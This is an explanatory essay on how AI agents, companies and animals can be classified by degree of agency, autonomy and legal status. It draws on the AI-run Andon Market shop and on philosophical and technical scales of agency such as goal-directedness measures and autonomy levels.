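# Classifying non-human actors by degree of agency and capability

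## Persons, things and scales: the ways to classify an actor

A non-human actor is anything other than an individual human being that acts in the world and may need rules of its own, such as an animal, a company, a state or an AI system. In law and everyday thought, people mostly sort such actors into binary categories, such as "person" or "machine", which an actor is either wholly in or wholly out of. An actor can fit a graded category to a greater or lesser degree. Engineers already grade self-driving cars this way, from no automation upwards, and AI researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a task by taking actions such as sending emails or spending money. In principle, the same approach could cover animals and organisations, with duties or protections that increase with an actor's agency or capability.

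Luna, an AI agent that manages a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, is hard to place in the usual categories. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave in real businesses, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the task of running the business. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired two full-time workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer.

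*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how a worker lost the job in August 2026 after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but failed to apply it, instead issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Luna recommended parting ways with the worker only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker still suited the job. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. This human involvement is hard to reconcile with the lab's description of its businesses, relayed by Lichtenberg, as having no human decision-makers.

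Luna is hard to classify. It is listed as "Owner" on Andon Market's homepage, but Andon Labs holds the lease and the employment contracts. The model in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an earlier experiment with Andon Labs, was also described in its instructions as the owner, but a prompt can't transfer property. "Manager" comes closer, except that a human manager has a contract and can be held liable in court. "Tool" seems wrong as well, since no person chose the candles.

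### Two boxes

Lawyers would classify Luna as a thing. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name, and anything else is a thing that persons may own or use. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), the vast majority of legal systems recognise two forms of person. Natural persons qualify simply by being human. Juridical persons are non-human entities, most commonly companies, to which the law grants certain rights and duties.

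Software that makes deals fits neither description. Statutes such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States make its contracts valid without making it a party to them. Chesterman notes that when an algorithm errs, the law treats it as an extension of its user, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. The word "agent" is also misleading here. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American agency law, which defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another. Under that definition, an AI agent cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

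The categories of person and thing already fit some actors poorly before AI. A company has no body and feels nothing, yet the law classes it as a person, as it does a human being, and legal theorists still disagree about why. Some regard the corporate person as shorthand for a set of agreements among people. Others regard it as a creation of the state, and a third group holds that a company develops interests and an identity of its own. Chesterman also lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador as legal persons. It is hard to name a property that all of these share, except that a legislature or court classed them as persons.

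A dog pursues goals and feels pain, but most legal systems class it as property, though cruelty laws in many countries limit what its owner may do to it. Roman law also classed slaves as property, but a slave could act as more than his master's instrument through the *peculium*, a fund that the master let him manage. Some legal scholars now treat the *peculium* as a model for AI. Cases like these have led other scholars to see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, some of which a legislature can grant without the rest.

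Ordinary thought relies more on a division between humans and machines, though people seem to apply it inconsistently. In *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Sherwood News asked Luna about its job, union busting and whether an AI deserves compensation, under a headline calling it "not a real person at all". Nass and colleagues showed in 1994 that people apply social rules and expectations to computers while fully aware that the computers are not human (cited in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). Users of Eliza, a 1960s program that rephrased whatever they typed, often went further and believed it understood them, even after someone had explained how it worked.

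How a person treats a machine is weak evidence of how she would classify it. The human/machine division also leaves out actors that are neither, such as octopuses and companies. It is useful for little besides asking whether one is talking to a person or a computer.

### Four ways to classify

A binary category sorts actors into two classes, which is very useful when somebody has to act on the result. A landlord needs to know whether the party signing the lease can owe rent, and "to degree 0.6" would not help him. But a binary category hides all differences within each class. A bank with 50,000 employees and a company that exists only as a registration are equally legal persons, while Luna and a pocket calculator are equally things.

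Ordinal levels permit ranking. An ordinal level is a step on a ranked scale whose steps need not be equally far apart. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five such levels, which they define by the role left to the user:

1. Operator: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the work.
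3. Consultant: the agent takes the lead and asks the user for feedback and preferences.
4. Approver: the user's part shrinks to giving or refusing consent.
5. Observer: the user watches.

An agent at level 4 is more autonomous than one at level 2, but we can't infer from the scale that it is twice as autonomous, or that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. This makes averages unsafe, because comparisons between them can depend on which numbers label the levels. Suppose agent A works at levels 1 and 4 on two tasks, and agent B works at level 3 on both. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so B looks more autonomous. If we relabel the five levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50, their order is unchanged, so the new labels carry the same information. But A now averages 5.5 and B still averages 3, so A looks more autonomous.

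The number of levels is also chosen partly for convenience. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels of technical capability for AI agents but acknowledges that some organisations may prefer a different number. It describes the levels as unevenly spaced, with a large jump between C2 and C3, and treats at least part of what underlies them as a continuous spectrum with blurred boundaries.

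A continuous score shows how far apart two actors are. The worker at Andon Market was late for about 74% of shifts, so a colleague late for 37% would have been late half as often. This comparison is valid because the scale has equal units and a true zero. For an AI agent, the matching score might be the share of its decisions that it makes without human input. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by Andon Market in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and takes questions to "the Board" when it gets stuck. This is a self-description, and no outside audit supports it. Even if the claim is true, the score counts ordering greeting cards and ending somebody's job as one decision each, though the second is the one that people at the lab reviewed. Weighting decisions by importance would fix this, but the score would then partly measure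 the judgement of whoever chose the weights.

A profile scores an actor on several dimensions separately, so actors can be compared on each one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build what they call agentic profiles from four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They profile four varied systems, including AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and a Waymo driverless car. Profiles do not provide a complete ranking, because one actor ranks clearly above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If it is ahead on autonomy but behind on generality, the two cannot be ranked overall until someone decides how much each dimension matters.

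Weights can combine a profile of numerical scores into a single score. Cut points turn that score into levels, and a single cutoff, the point on a scale at which a rule starts to apply, turns it into a binary category. These conversions can't be reversed. A regulator who wants a sharp line can therefore still collect detailed scores, whereas one who has recorded only "agent" or "not an agent" has no data for grading actors by degree.

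### Five properties that people run together

A scale also needs something specific to measure, and "how advanced is it?" combines at least five properties. Capability is what an entity can achieve when it tries, whether or not anyone lets it act alone. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting on an environment, though theories differ on what else it requires. Autonomy is how far a system acts without direction or approval from someone else. Moral status is the standing of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Legal status is the rights, duties and powers that the law gives an entity. Legal personhood is its best-known form.

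Writing about AI often blurs the first three. Feng and colleagues observe that earlier writers used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in their discussion of autonomy, explain *agency* as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Measurements blur them too. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most autonomy evaluations rely on capability benchmarks. Such a benchmark gives the same score to an agent that must ask before every step and to an identical agent running unsupervised, although the second can do much more damage before anyone notices.

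Feng and colleagues use examples to show that agency and autonomy can vary separately. They imagine an agent with a fixed model, set of tools and computer, which is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search queries. At level 3, the agent writes the plan and does the reading, and the user comments. Only the agent's autonomy differs between the two levels. They also describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. It has little agency, in their sense, but a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

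These are sketches rather than experiments, and they show that the properties can vary separately, but not that they usually do. A developer has an obvious reason to give more freedom to a system that makes fewer mistakes. *Separating Capability from Permission* sensibly argues that an assessment of capability should inform, but not determine, how much autonomy an organisation allows.

Moral and legal status come apart from the other three, and from each other, in quite ordinary cases:

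- A chess engine can beat any human player. Its capability is extreme and very narrow, whatever agency it has ends at the edge of the board, and hardly anyone thinks that it has interests that could count.
- A newborn can achieve almost nothing and depends on others for everything. It has full legal personhood and, on nearly every moral view, a strong claim to protection.
- A shell company, one with no staff and no business of its own, can own a building and sue its neighbour. It has legal status and next to nothing else.
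- A wild octopus hunts, explores and hides without anyone's direction. It has agency and autonomy, plausibly some moral status, and no legal personhood.

Chesterman distinguishes instrumental reasons for granting personhood, such as easier commerce and clearer responsibility, from inherent reasons, which appeal to the entity's moral worth. Companies are legal persons mainly for instrumental reasons, so the shell company is less unusual than it looks. A legislature could therefore make an AI system a legal person without believing that anything can go well or badly for it, and a being with real interests might wait a long time to be granted personhood.

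The table classifies Luna, Andon Labs and a wild octopus under each of the four schemes. The placements are rough judgements, and the ordinal row extends a scale designed for software to actors that are not software.

| Scheme | Luna (AI agent) | Andon Labs (company) | Wild octopus (animal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary category: legal person? | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinal level: role left to the user | Approver for a dismissal, nearer observer for stock and prices | Observer on most matters, if shareholders count as the user | No user, so no level |
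| Continuous score: share of decisions without outside direction or approval | High, but below 100% | High, but below 100% | 100% |
| Profile: capability | Broad but unreliable | Broad | Narrow outside its habitat |
| Profile: agency | Yes on undemanding definitions, disputed on others | Yes, if organisations can have aims of their own | Yes |
| Profile: autonomy | High, with human intervention | High, within the law | Complete |
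| Profile: moral status | Open question | None on most views | Plausible |
| Profile: legal status | None of its own | Juridical person | None of its own |

The binary row groups Luna with the octopus, which is legally correct but gives almost no other information about either. The continuous row places the octopus at the top, above a company that signs leases and employs people, because it measures only freedom from outside direction. Even the ordinal row rates Luna slightly too high, since people at the lab both started the dismissal process and approved its result.

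Disputes over grading involve two questions. The first is whether the underlying properties, agency above all, come in degrees. The second is whether the categories people build on those properties should also come in degrees. Answering one does not settle the other. Age is continuous, but most countries set a fixed voting age, and few people think this misunderstands what age is. Conversely, the capacity to feel pain might turn out to be all-or-nothing, but a legislature unsure which animals have it could still reasonably give more protection to those more likely to have it. Getting from "agency is a matter of degree" to "legal categories should be graded" therefore requires another premise, and much of the disagreement is about what that premise would have to be.

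## Whether agency comes in degrees

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets cold, and a dog scratches at the door when it wants to go out. Both act on their surroundings in ways that tend to produce a particular result, but most people would call only the dog an agent. Some philosophers have argued that the dog has a lot of something that the thermostat has a little of. Others have argued that the dog has something the thermostat lacks altogether. If they are right, a scale of agency should leave thermostats out.

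### Theories that make agency a matter of degree

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of predicting what a system will do. We take the physical stance when we look at the system's physical properties, the design stance when we assume that it will work as its maker intended, and the intentional stance when we treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and ask what it would then do. Dennett thought that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*).

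On this view, agency comes in degrees because treating a system as an agent helps to predict some systems more than others. Someone could predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by supposing that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is colder, but knowing that a switch closes below 20°C would work just as well. Treating a chess engine as an agent helps much more. Nobody can work through its calculations by hand, but anyone who assumes that it is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

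How much it helps to attribute beliefs and desires to something depends partly on who is predicting its behavior. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict a dog's behavior from its atoms alone, and it would be odd if the dog stopped being an agent as a result.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders proposed three features of agency: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) explains these as perceiving and responding to an environment, acting without constant outside direction, and changing one's behaviour through experience. None of the three obviously requires a mind or a living body.

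An ordinary thermostat is interactive and, once someone has set the dial, autonomous, but it isn't adaptable. Whether it is an agent depends on how one reads the list of features. Formosa and colleagues treat them as criteria for basic agency, which suggests that a system needs all of them. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) treats them as progressively more demanding points on a spectrum, which would put the thermostat near the bottom.

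### Theories that set a minimum

On the standard view in philosophy, an agent needs mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause its actions. Donald Davidson's version, which Fourie outlines, pairs a desire or similar attitude with a belief. If a man opens the fridge because he wants milk and believes there is some inside, that desire and belief both cause and explain his action. No such pair causes a knee to jerk under a doctor's hammer, so the jerk isn't an action.

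It is less clear which systems meet this minimum, because philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays between a system's inputs and outputs. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros favour a different approach but concede that a functionalist can comfortably count large language models as agents, because the models draw inferences from something like a representation of the world. According to Timaite and Castelle in *Agents without Agency* (2025), John Searle held instead that such mental states have a biological origin. In his view, a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding anything.

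Enactivists, who think that minds grow out of the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, set a different minimum. In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set out three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so no observer has to draw the line. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane, while a gas has only the limits that its container gives it.
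- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its exchanges with the environment. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten fails this condition, because the mother controls the exchange.
- Normativity: the system regulates those exchanges by norms of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the person's body but serves no such norm, so it isn't an action.

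Interactional asymmetry was the hardest of these to define. Barandiaran and colleagues considered requiring that the agent supply the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird supplies very little. They also considered looking for statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes in the environment, but someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it behave almost identically on the way down. They settled on a weaker condition, that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it interacts with its environment, as the diver does by jumping.

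A system is an agent if and only if it meets all three conditions. Bacteria that swim towards food qualify. The conditions don't require a system to be alive, so an artificial system could in principle qualify too.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must define itself. If an observer has to decide where a system begins and ends, the observer must already be an agent, and we would need another observer to explain her. This regress shows that some agents must define themselves, but it stops at the first living observer, so machines whose boundaries and goals come from people could still be agents. The two sides disagree about whether to call such machines agents or only tools.

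Barandiaran and Almendros conclude from these conditions that a language model, which they call "a library-that-talks", is not an agent. A model fails individuality because its own activity doesn't produce or affect it, since answering a question leaves the trained network unchanged. It fails normativity because its goals come from outside. It partly fails interactional asymmetry because it does nothing until it receives a prompt.

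They also discuss the memory, planning and tools that developers add to turn a model into an agent, and compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes. These additions weaken the argument based on asymmetry, because Luna can place orders without waiting for a customer to type something, and what it stores can affect what it does months later. But Luna does not build or repair the computers it runs on, and the model would not be damaged if the shop went bankrupt. Better performance would not change this, because the individuality and normativity conditions concern how a system maintains itself, not how well it does its job.

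### Does present AI lack genuine agency?

Formosa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a broader argument. They define basic agency as goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and their example is again a bacterium adjusting its course to survive. They argue that present AI systems lack basic agency because these systems optimise objectives that people gave them and depend on static training data. AI systems also lack the much more demanding abilities that full autonomy requires, which are setting one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options, and reflecting critically on one's values.

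The claim about objectives is weaker than it looks, because a bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal either. The bacterium differs in that its goal is its own continuation, so the argument depends on the enactivist condition of normativity and will not persuade anyone who rejects that condition. The claim about static data fits a bare model better than an agent with memory. Luna's lapse over its own attendance policy suggests that it can use what it has stored, but not reliably.

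AI's failure to meet the requirements for full autonomy doesn't prove that it lacks agency altogether, since dogs and newborn babies don't meet them either. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people whose values come from oppressive upbringings. Such people may lack full autonomy, but they clearly act, so the comparison supports placing AI low on the autonomy spectrum more than it supports denying that AI has agency. Formosa and colleagues accept that a future system without consciousness might achieve a limited form of moral agency.

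### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a formula. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random:

MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is what it observes beforehand, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum covers every decision, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Each *q* is a model of how something pursuing the goal might behave. There is one *q* for every level of success, from hopeless to perfect, and each is as random as its level of success allows, so it builds in no other assumptions. "Max" means that we use the *q* that best predicts the system's actions.

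Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and then moves towards or away from it. The goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

1. Find the best model. Every cheese-seeking model here amounts to a probability of moving towards the cheese, and the one that predicts this mouse best has a probability of 0.8.
2. Score its predictions. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
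3. Score random guessing. With two options, this is ln 0.5 = −0.69.
4. Subtract. The result is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The scale isn't linear, so a mouse that goes to the cheese 60% of the time scores only 0.02. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since avoiding something so reliably is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

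"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that doubling the value of a goal leaves a system's goal-directedness score unchanged, and that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. The paper also tests the measure in a small grid world, where a simulated agent tries to reach a target square without stepping off a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as its moves became more random. A perfect agent's score also fell as the target grew larger, because hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

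This last result shows that MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness rather than the amount of agency, so a system can score higher by making more decisions. A thermostat that makes 200 on-or-off choices, each the only right one for its target temperature, scores 200 × ln 2, or about 139. A chess engine that picks from 30 legal moves can't score more than ln 30, or about 3.4, per move, which is 136 over 40 moves. Dividing each score by its maximum would remove the advantage of running for longer, but a flawless thermostat would then score 100%, which no chess engine could beat. Dennett's stance implies that the thermostat has very little agency, because a simpler explanation of its behaviour works just as well. MEG doesn't take that explanation into account because it compares the goal only with random behaviour.

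MacDermott and colleagues list further limits. The score depends heavily on which variables the goal concerns. Any system that always gives the same response to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. If a system steers something nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. Computing the score also requires running various policies in the environment, which may be infeasible for large systems. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations.

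### Choosing a frame of reference

According to Abel and colleagues, every measurement of agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from a looser version of the enactivist conditions, with adaptivity as a separate fourth condition, and argue that each one requires a decision that the system itself doesn't settle:

- Boundary: when a person feels her way with a stick, the stick could be part of the agent or part of the environment.
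- Source of action: one choice of causal variables can identify an agent where another choice finds none.
- Goal: we can describe a broken thermostat that is stuck on 20°C as having the goal of setting the room to 20°C, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill.
- Adaptivity: a system with a fixed rule produces different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes, so it is adaptive in one sense and not in the other.

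A reference frame consists of all four decisions. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they give neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof.

Agency could still come in degrees even if it depends on the frame of reference, as Abel and colleagues argue. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both are valid. We can compare two systems as long as we use the same frame for both. The bigger problem is that Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. If nothing favoured one frame over another, a company that wanted a low score for its product could pick a frame that produced one.

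One suggested remedy is to prefer frames with more predictive or explanatory power. This would probably rule out treating a rock as an agent, since we can predict its motion from gravity without assuming it has a goal of rolling downhill. Enactivists would also deny that we can always choose the frame, because a bacterium's membrane exists whether or not anyone draws a boundary there.

### Five systems compared

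The table applies each theory to five systems. Some of the verdicts, such as the enactivist ones on bacteria and language models, come from the theories' defenders. The rest come from applying the theories' stated criteria, and defenders might dispute them.

| Theory | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess engine | Language-model agent | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Very little agency | A little | A lot, within chess | A lot, but uneven | A lot |
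| Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | Two of the three | All three | Two of the three after training | All three, if it has memory | All three |
| Mental states that cause action | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, unless beliefs require language |
| Enactivist conditions | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Basic agency (Formosa and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MEG | High for temperature | Above zero for reaching food | High for winning | Depends on the goal chosen | High for reaching food |

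Only the dog ranks high on every account of agency. The philosopher Helen Steward argues that most animals, and perhaps all, have agency, as *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reports. The ranking of the bacterium and the chess engine reverses most clearly between accounts. On Dennett's view, the engine has more agency, because assuming it has a goal explains so much of what it does. On the enactivist view, only the bacterium is an agent, because it will die if it fails, while nothing happens to the engine if it loses.

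Learning makes the engine's degree of agency harder to judge. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes how AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached championship level by playing against itself, and how its developers found that removing human input improved its play. Because people set its goal of winning but not its way of playing, "pre-programmed" describes its objective much better than its behaviour.

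More data about the engine or the bacterium wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the theories apply different standards. The intentional stance and MEG concern how well a goal accounts for behaviour, while the enactivist conditions concern whether the system itself has anything to lose. An AI agent can do very well by the first standard and fail the second completely, so the theories diverge more on AI agents than on the dog or the thermostat.

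### Is agency a quantity at all?

Timaite and Castelle quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured" and that it isn't useful to speak of having more, less or even no agency. They apply this to AI, arguing that agency is a status that people attribute to each other, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings. In some languages, grammar gives clues to these attributions. In Samoan, for example, the way a speaker marks a noun can indicate whether she sees the person or thing it names as an agent. Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people found a chatbot agent-like after talking to it and others did not.

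This is a plausible account of how people use the word, but it doesn't rule out measurement. MacDermott's mouse would go to the cheese 80% of the time whatever anyone attributed to it. Even if one refused to call this agency, the number would still describe something about the mouse. Attributions can also vary in amount, since 30% of observers might regard one chatbot as an agent while 90% regard another as one. Ahearn's position also doesn't support a strict minimum, because she objects to "no agency" as much as to "less agency".

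Timaite and Castelle's argument about incentives is stronger. A company that convinces the public that its AI has a lot of agency may find it easier to blame the AI when something goes wrong. Andon Labs's description of its businesses as free of human decision-makers could have this effect. A high agency score should not automatically reduce the responsibility of the people who built or deployed the system. This is a reason to be careful about the conclusions we draw from a score, but two systems could still differ in agency.

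### Kinds of agency

Fourie argues that grading agency leaves out the separate question of what kind of agency an actor has. He combines three distinctions (moral or legal, individual or collective, human or non-human) into eight kinds and rates each by how widely people accept it.

| Kind of agency | Example | Fourie's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who is answerable for her choices | Conventional |
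| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation that sues in its own name | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation that bears guilt for an atrocity | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A nation that owes reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation with moral duties of its own | Contested |
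| Individual, legal, non-human | An AI system that is itself liable | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system that is itself to blame | Controversial |

The typology is useful because people who discuss AI agency often mean moral agency, which is a very demanding standard. Fourie points out that an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it doesn't meet that standard. He also separates legal personhood from legal agency, which is the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. A newborn, for example, is a legal person but can't sign a contract. Animals are harder to classify, since Fourie mentions them both alongside corporations and as the original candidates for individual, legal, non-human agency.

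Fourie is right that no score can determine which kind of agency an actor has. A bear that steals food from campers has plenty of agency, but as Formosa and colleagues note, we don't normally blame it for theft. The kind and degree of agency are still related, because moral agency seems to require enough agency to understand and follow moral reasons. A low score on those abilities would therefore rule it out. Degree also varies within a kind. For example, a child usually has less legal agency than an adult, although both are individual humans under the same law. A classification of actors therefore needs to include both kind and degree, and the agentic profiles of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still don't determine the kind.

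### A minimum with degrees above it

The view that agency comes in degrees is compatible with the view that it has a minimum. A person either owes money or doesn't, and debtors owe different amounts. Similarly, an actor could have no agency until it meets certain conditions, and then have more the further it exceeds them.

Several theories combine a threshold for agency with differences of degree. Barandiaran and colleagues give yes-or-no verdicts, but they also write that normativity can be stronger or weaker. Formosa and colleagues require certain abilities for basic agency and place autonomy on a spectrum from simple machines to mature humans. Even MEG has a floor, since a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect.

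Chai and Railton allow that even a motion-sensitive light switch has the most basic dimension of agency, a disposition to respond to a stimulus in a fixed way, though they add that we don't credit it with much agency. Beyond this they describe seven capacities, including planning and learning, which systems can have to varying extents. A sponge larva that swims towards light and looks for somewhere to settle has a few of them, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand that follows the same path in a current has none, because only the current moves it.

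The minimum for agency need not be sharp. Chai and Railton think that agency evolved from parts that lacked it, and there may have been chemical systems for which "agent" was neither clearly true nor clearly false. Other things can still clearly be agents or clearly not be, just as some piles of bricks are clearly heaps and others clearly walls, though nobody can say exactly when a heap becomes a wall.

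The choice of minimum greatly affects which actors appear on the scale. Under Chai and Railton's minimum, Luna ranks well above a light switch. Under the enactivist minimum, Luna scores zero despite being able to run a shop, while a bacterium scores above zero. Someone who accepts the enactivist minimum can still rank AI systems by capability and autonomy, because neither requires a system to maintain itself or have norms of its own.

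## Scoring an actor on several dimensions at once

Whether a chess engine or a bacterium has more agency depends on the theory of agency used. The engine plans many moves ahead, while the bacterium moves through the physical world and keeps itself alive. One response is to score these abilities separately instead of picking a theory that makes one of them decisive. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes five dimensions, so that a system's agency is described by five separate scores rather than a single one.

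### Five dimensions of agency

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks out certain states and restores them when something disturbs them. Dung follows Dennett here, so a system qualifies if ascribing goals to it helps us to predict or understand it. All living things and chess engines qualify. A pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it tries to maintain.
- Autonomy: the system starts acting without anyone's prompting. It scores higher if its behaviour depends more on what it has learned than on what its designer or its genes built in, as with a cat that acquires new preferences over her life.
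- Efficacy: the system's goal-directed behaviour changes the world without someone else having to carry it out. Software that plays a video game scores low, because it changes only a virtual world.
- Planning: the system makes a series of connected decisions to reach a distant goal. At a minimum, it must have learned that some results are worth getting because of what they lead to.
- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. It is enough, on Dung's account, to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons and then endorse or revise them. Humans can do this, and perhaps some intelligent animals.

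Each dimension has degrees. For example, an animal acting from habit repeats what has worked before, whereas the more demanding kind of goal-directedness requires it to represent an action's result and how much that result is worth. Psychologists can distinguish the two by making a reward worthless. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and then learns, away from the lever, that the food makes it ill. It will press less as soon as it returns if it was pressing to get the food, but will carry on if it was pressing from habit.

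Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as a condition for any agency, so a robot that picks its movements at random isn't an agent, even if it starts by itself and knocks things over. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of each other. For example, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy in Dung's sense but score high on the other dimensions.

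The question of which of two systems has more agency may therefore have no answer. AlphaGo simulates future moves, so it can plan to some extent, which takes more intelligence than a bacterium has. But the bacterium acts on the physical world, while AlphaGo acts only on a game. Dung gives no way to weigh planning against efficacy, so on his account neither has more agency overall.

A single score would lose little information if the dimensions rose and fell together. Psychologists summarise many mental tests with one number because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Whether autonomous systems are usually also effective and good at planning is an empirical question, but AI systems seem unlikely to fit this pattern. A developer can give a model access to a company's bank account in an afternoon, which greatly increases its efficacy without changing its ability to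 plan.

Both the number of dimensions and the choice of these five are harder to justify. Dung defends the list as useful and leaves open whether it also captures what agency is. People with other purposes have chosen other lists. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, because it aims to measure and limit the agency of systems built on language models. That list leaves out efficacy, so an agent confined to a simulation could score as high as one that controls a factory.

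### Four scales with six levels each

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derived their four dimensions from seven definitions of an agent in computer science. They found autonomy, efficacy and some kind of goal in all seven. Generality is not explicit in every definition, but they included it because knowing a system's breadth helps forecast its effects. They left out any dimension like Dung's intentionality because they don't require an AI agent to have mental states like a person's.

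The table paraphrases three of their scales. They adapted the autonomy levels from those engineers use for self-driving cars. The "principal" is the person or group that directs the system.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Can't do any task |
| 1 | Does one task alone, the rest under direct oversight | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
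| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex series of actions | A family of similar tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human thought |
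| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Sets its own goals without limit and interprets vague instructions | All human cognitive tasks |

Goal complexity is the least intuitive of these dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a large maze with many junctions, and say that a goal is also more complex if it involves balancing several aims or achieving one thing while preventing another. But their levels mainly depend on how a goal divides into parts. AlphaGo gets only GC.2 because its single goal is to win, even though Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe. A chatbot that handles a range of complicated requests gets GC.3.

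### How impact and environment determine efficacy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive an agent's efficacy from how much it can change its environment and what kind of environment that is. Its impact can be constrained (small, local and usually temporary), intermediate (substantial and lasting) or comprehensive (approaching full control). A simulated environment is contained and can often be reset. In a mediated one, the agent affects the real world only through people, for example by giving advice that they follow. In a physical one, it acts on objects directly.

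| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A robot vacuum cleaner makes small changes to a physical room, so it gets E.3. A system whose advice permanently changes how a hospital treats patients has intermediate impact through people, so it also gets E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say these equal scores show how an environment can amplify limited capabilities.

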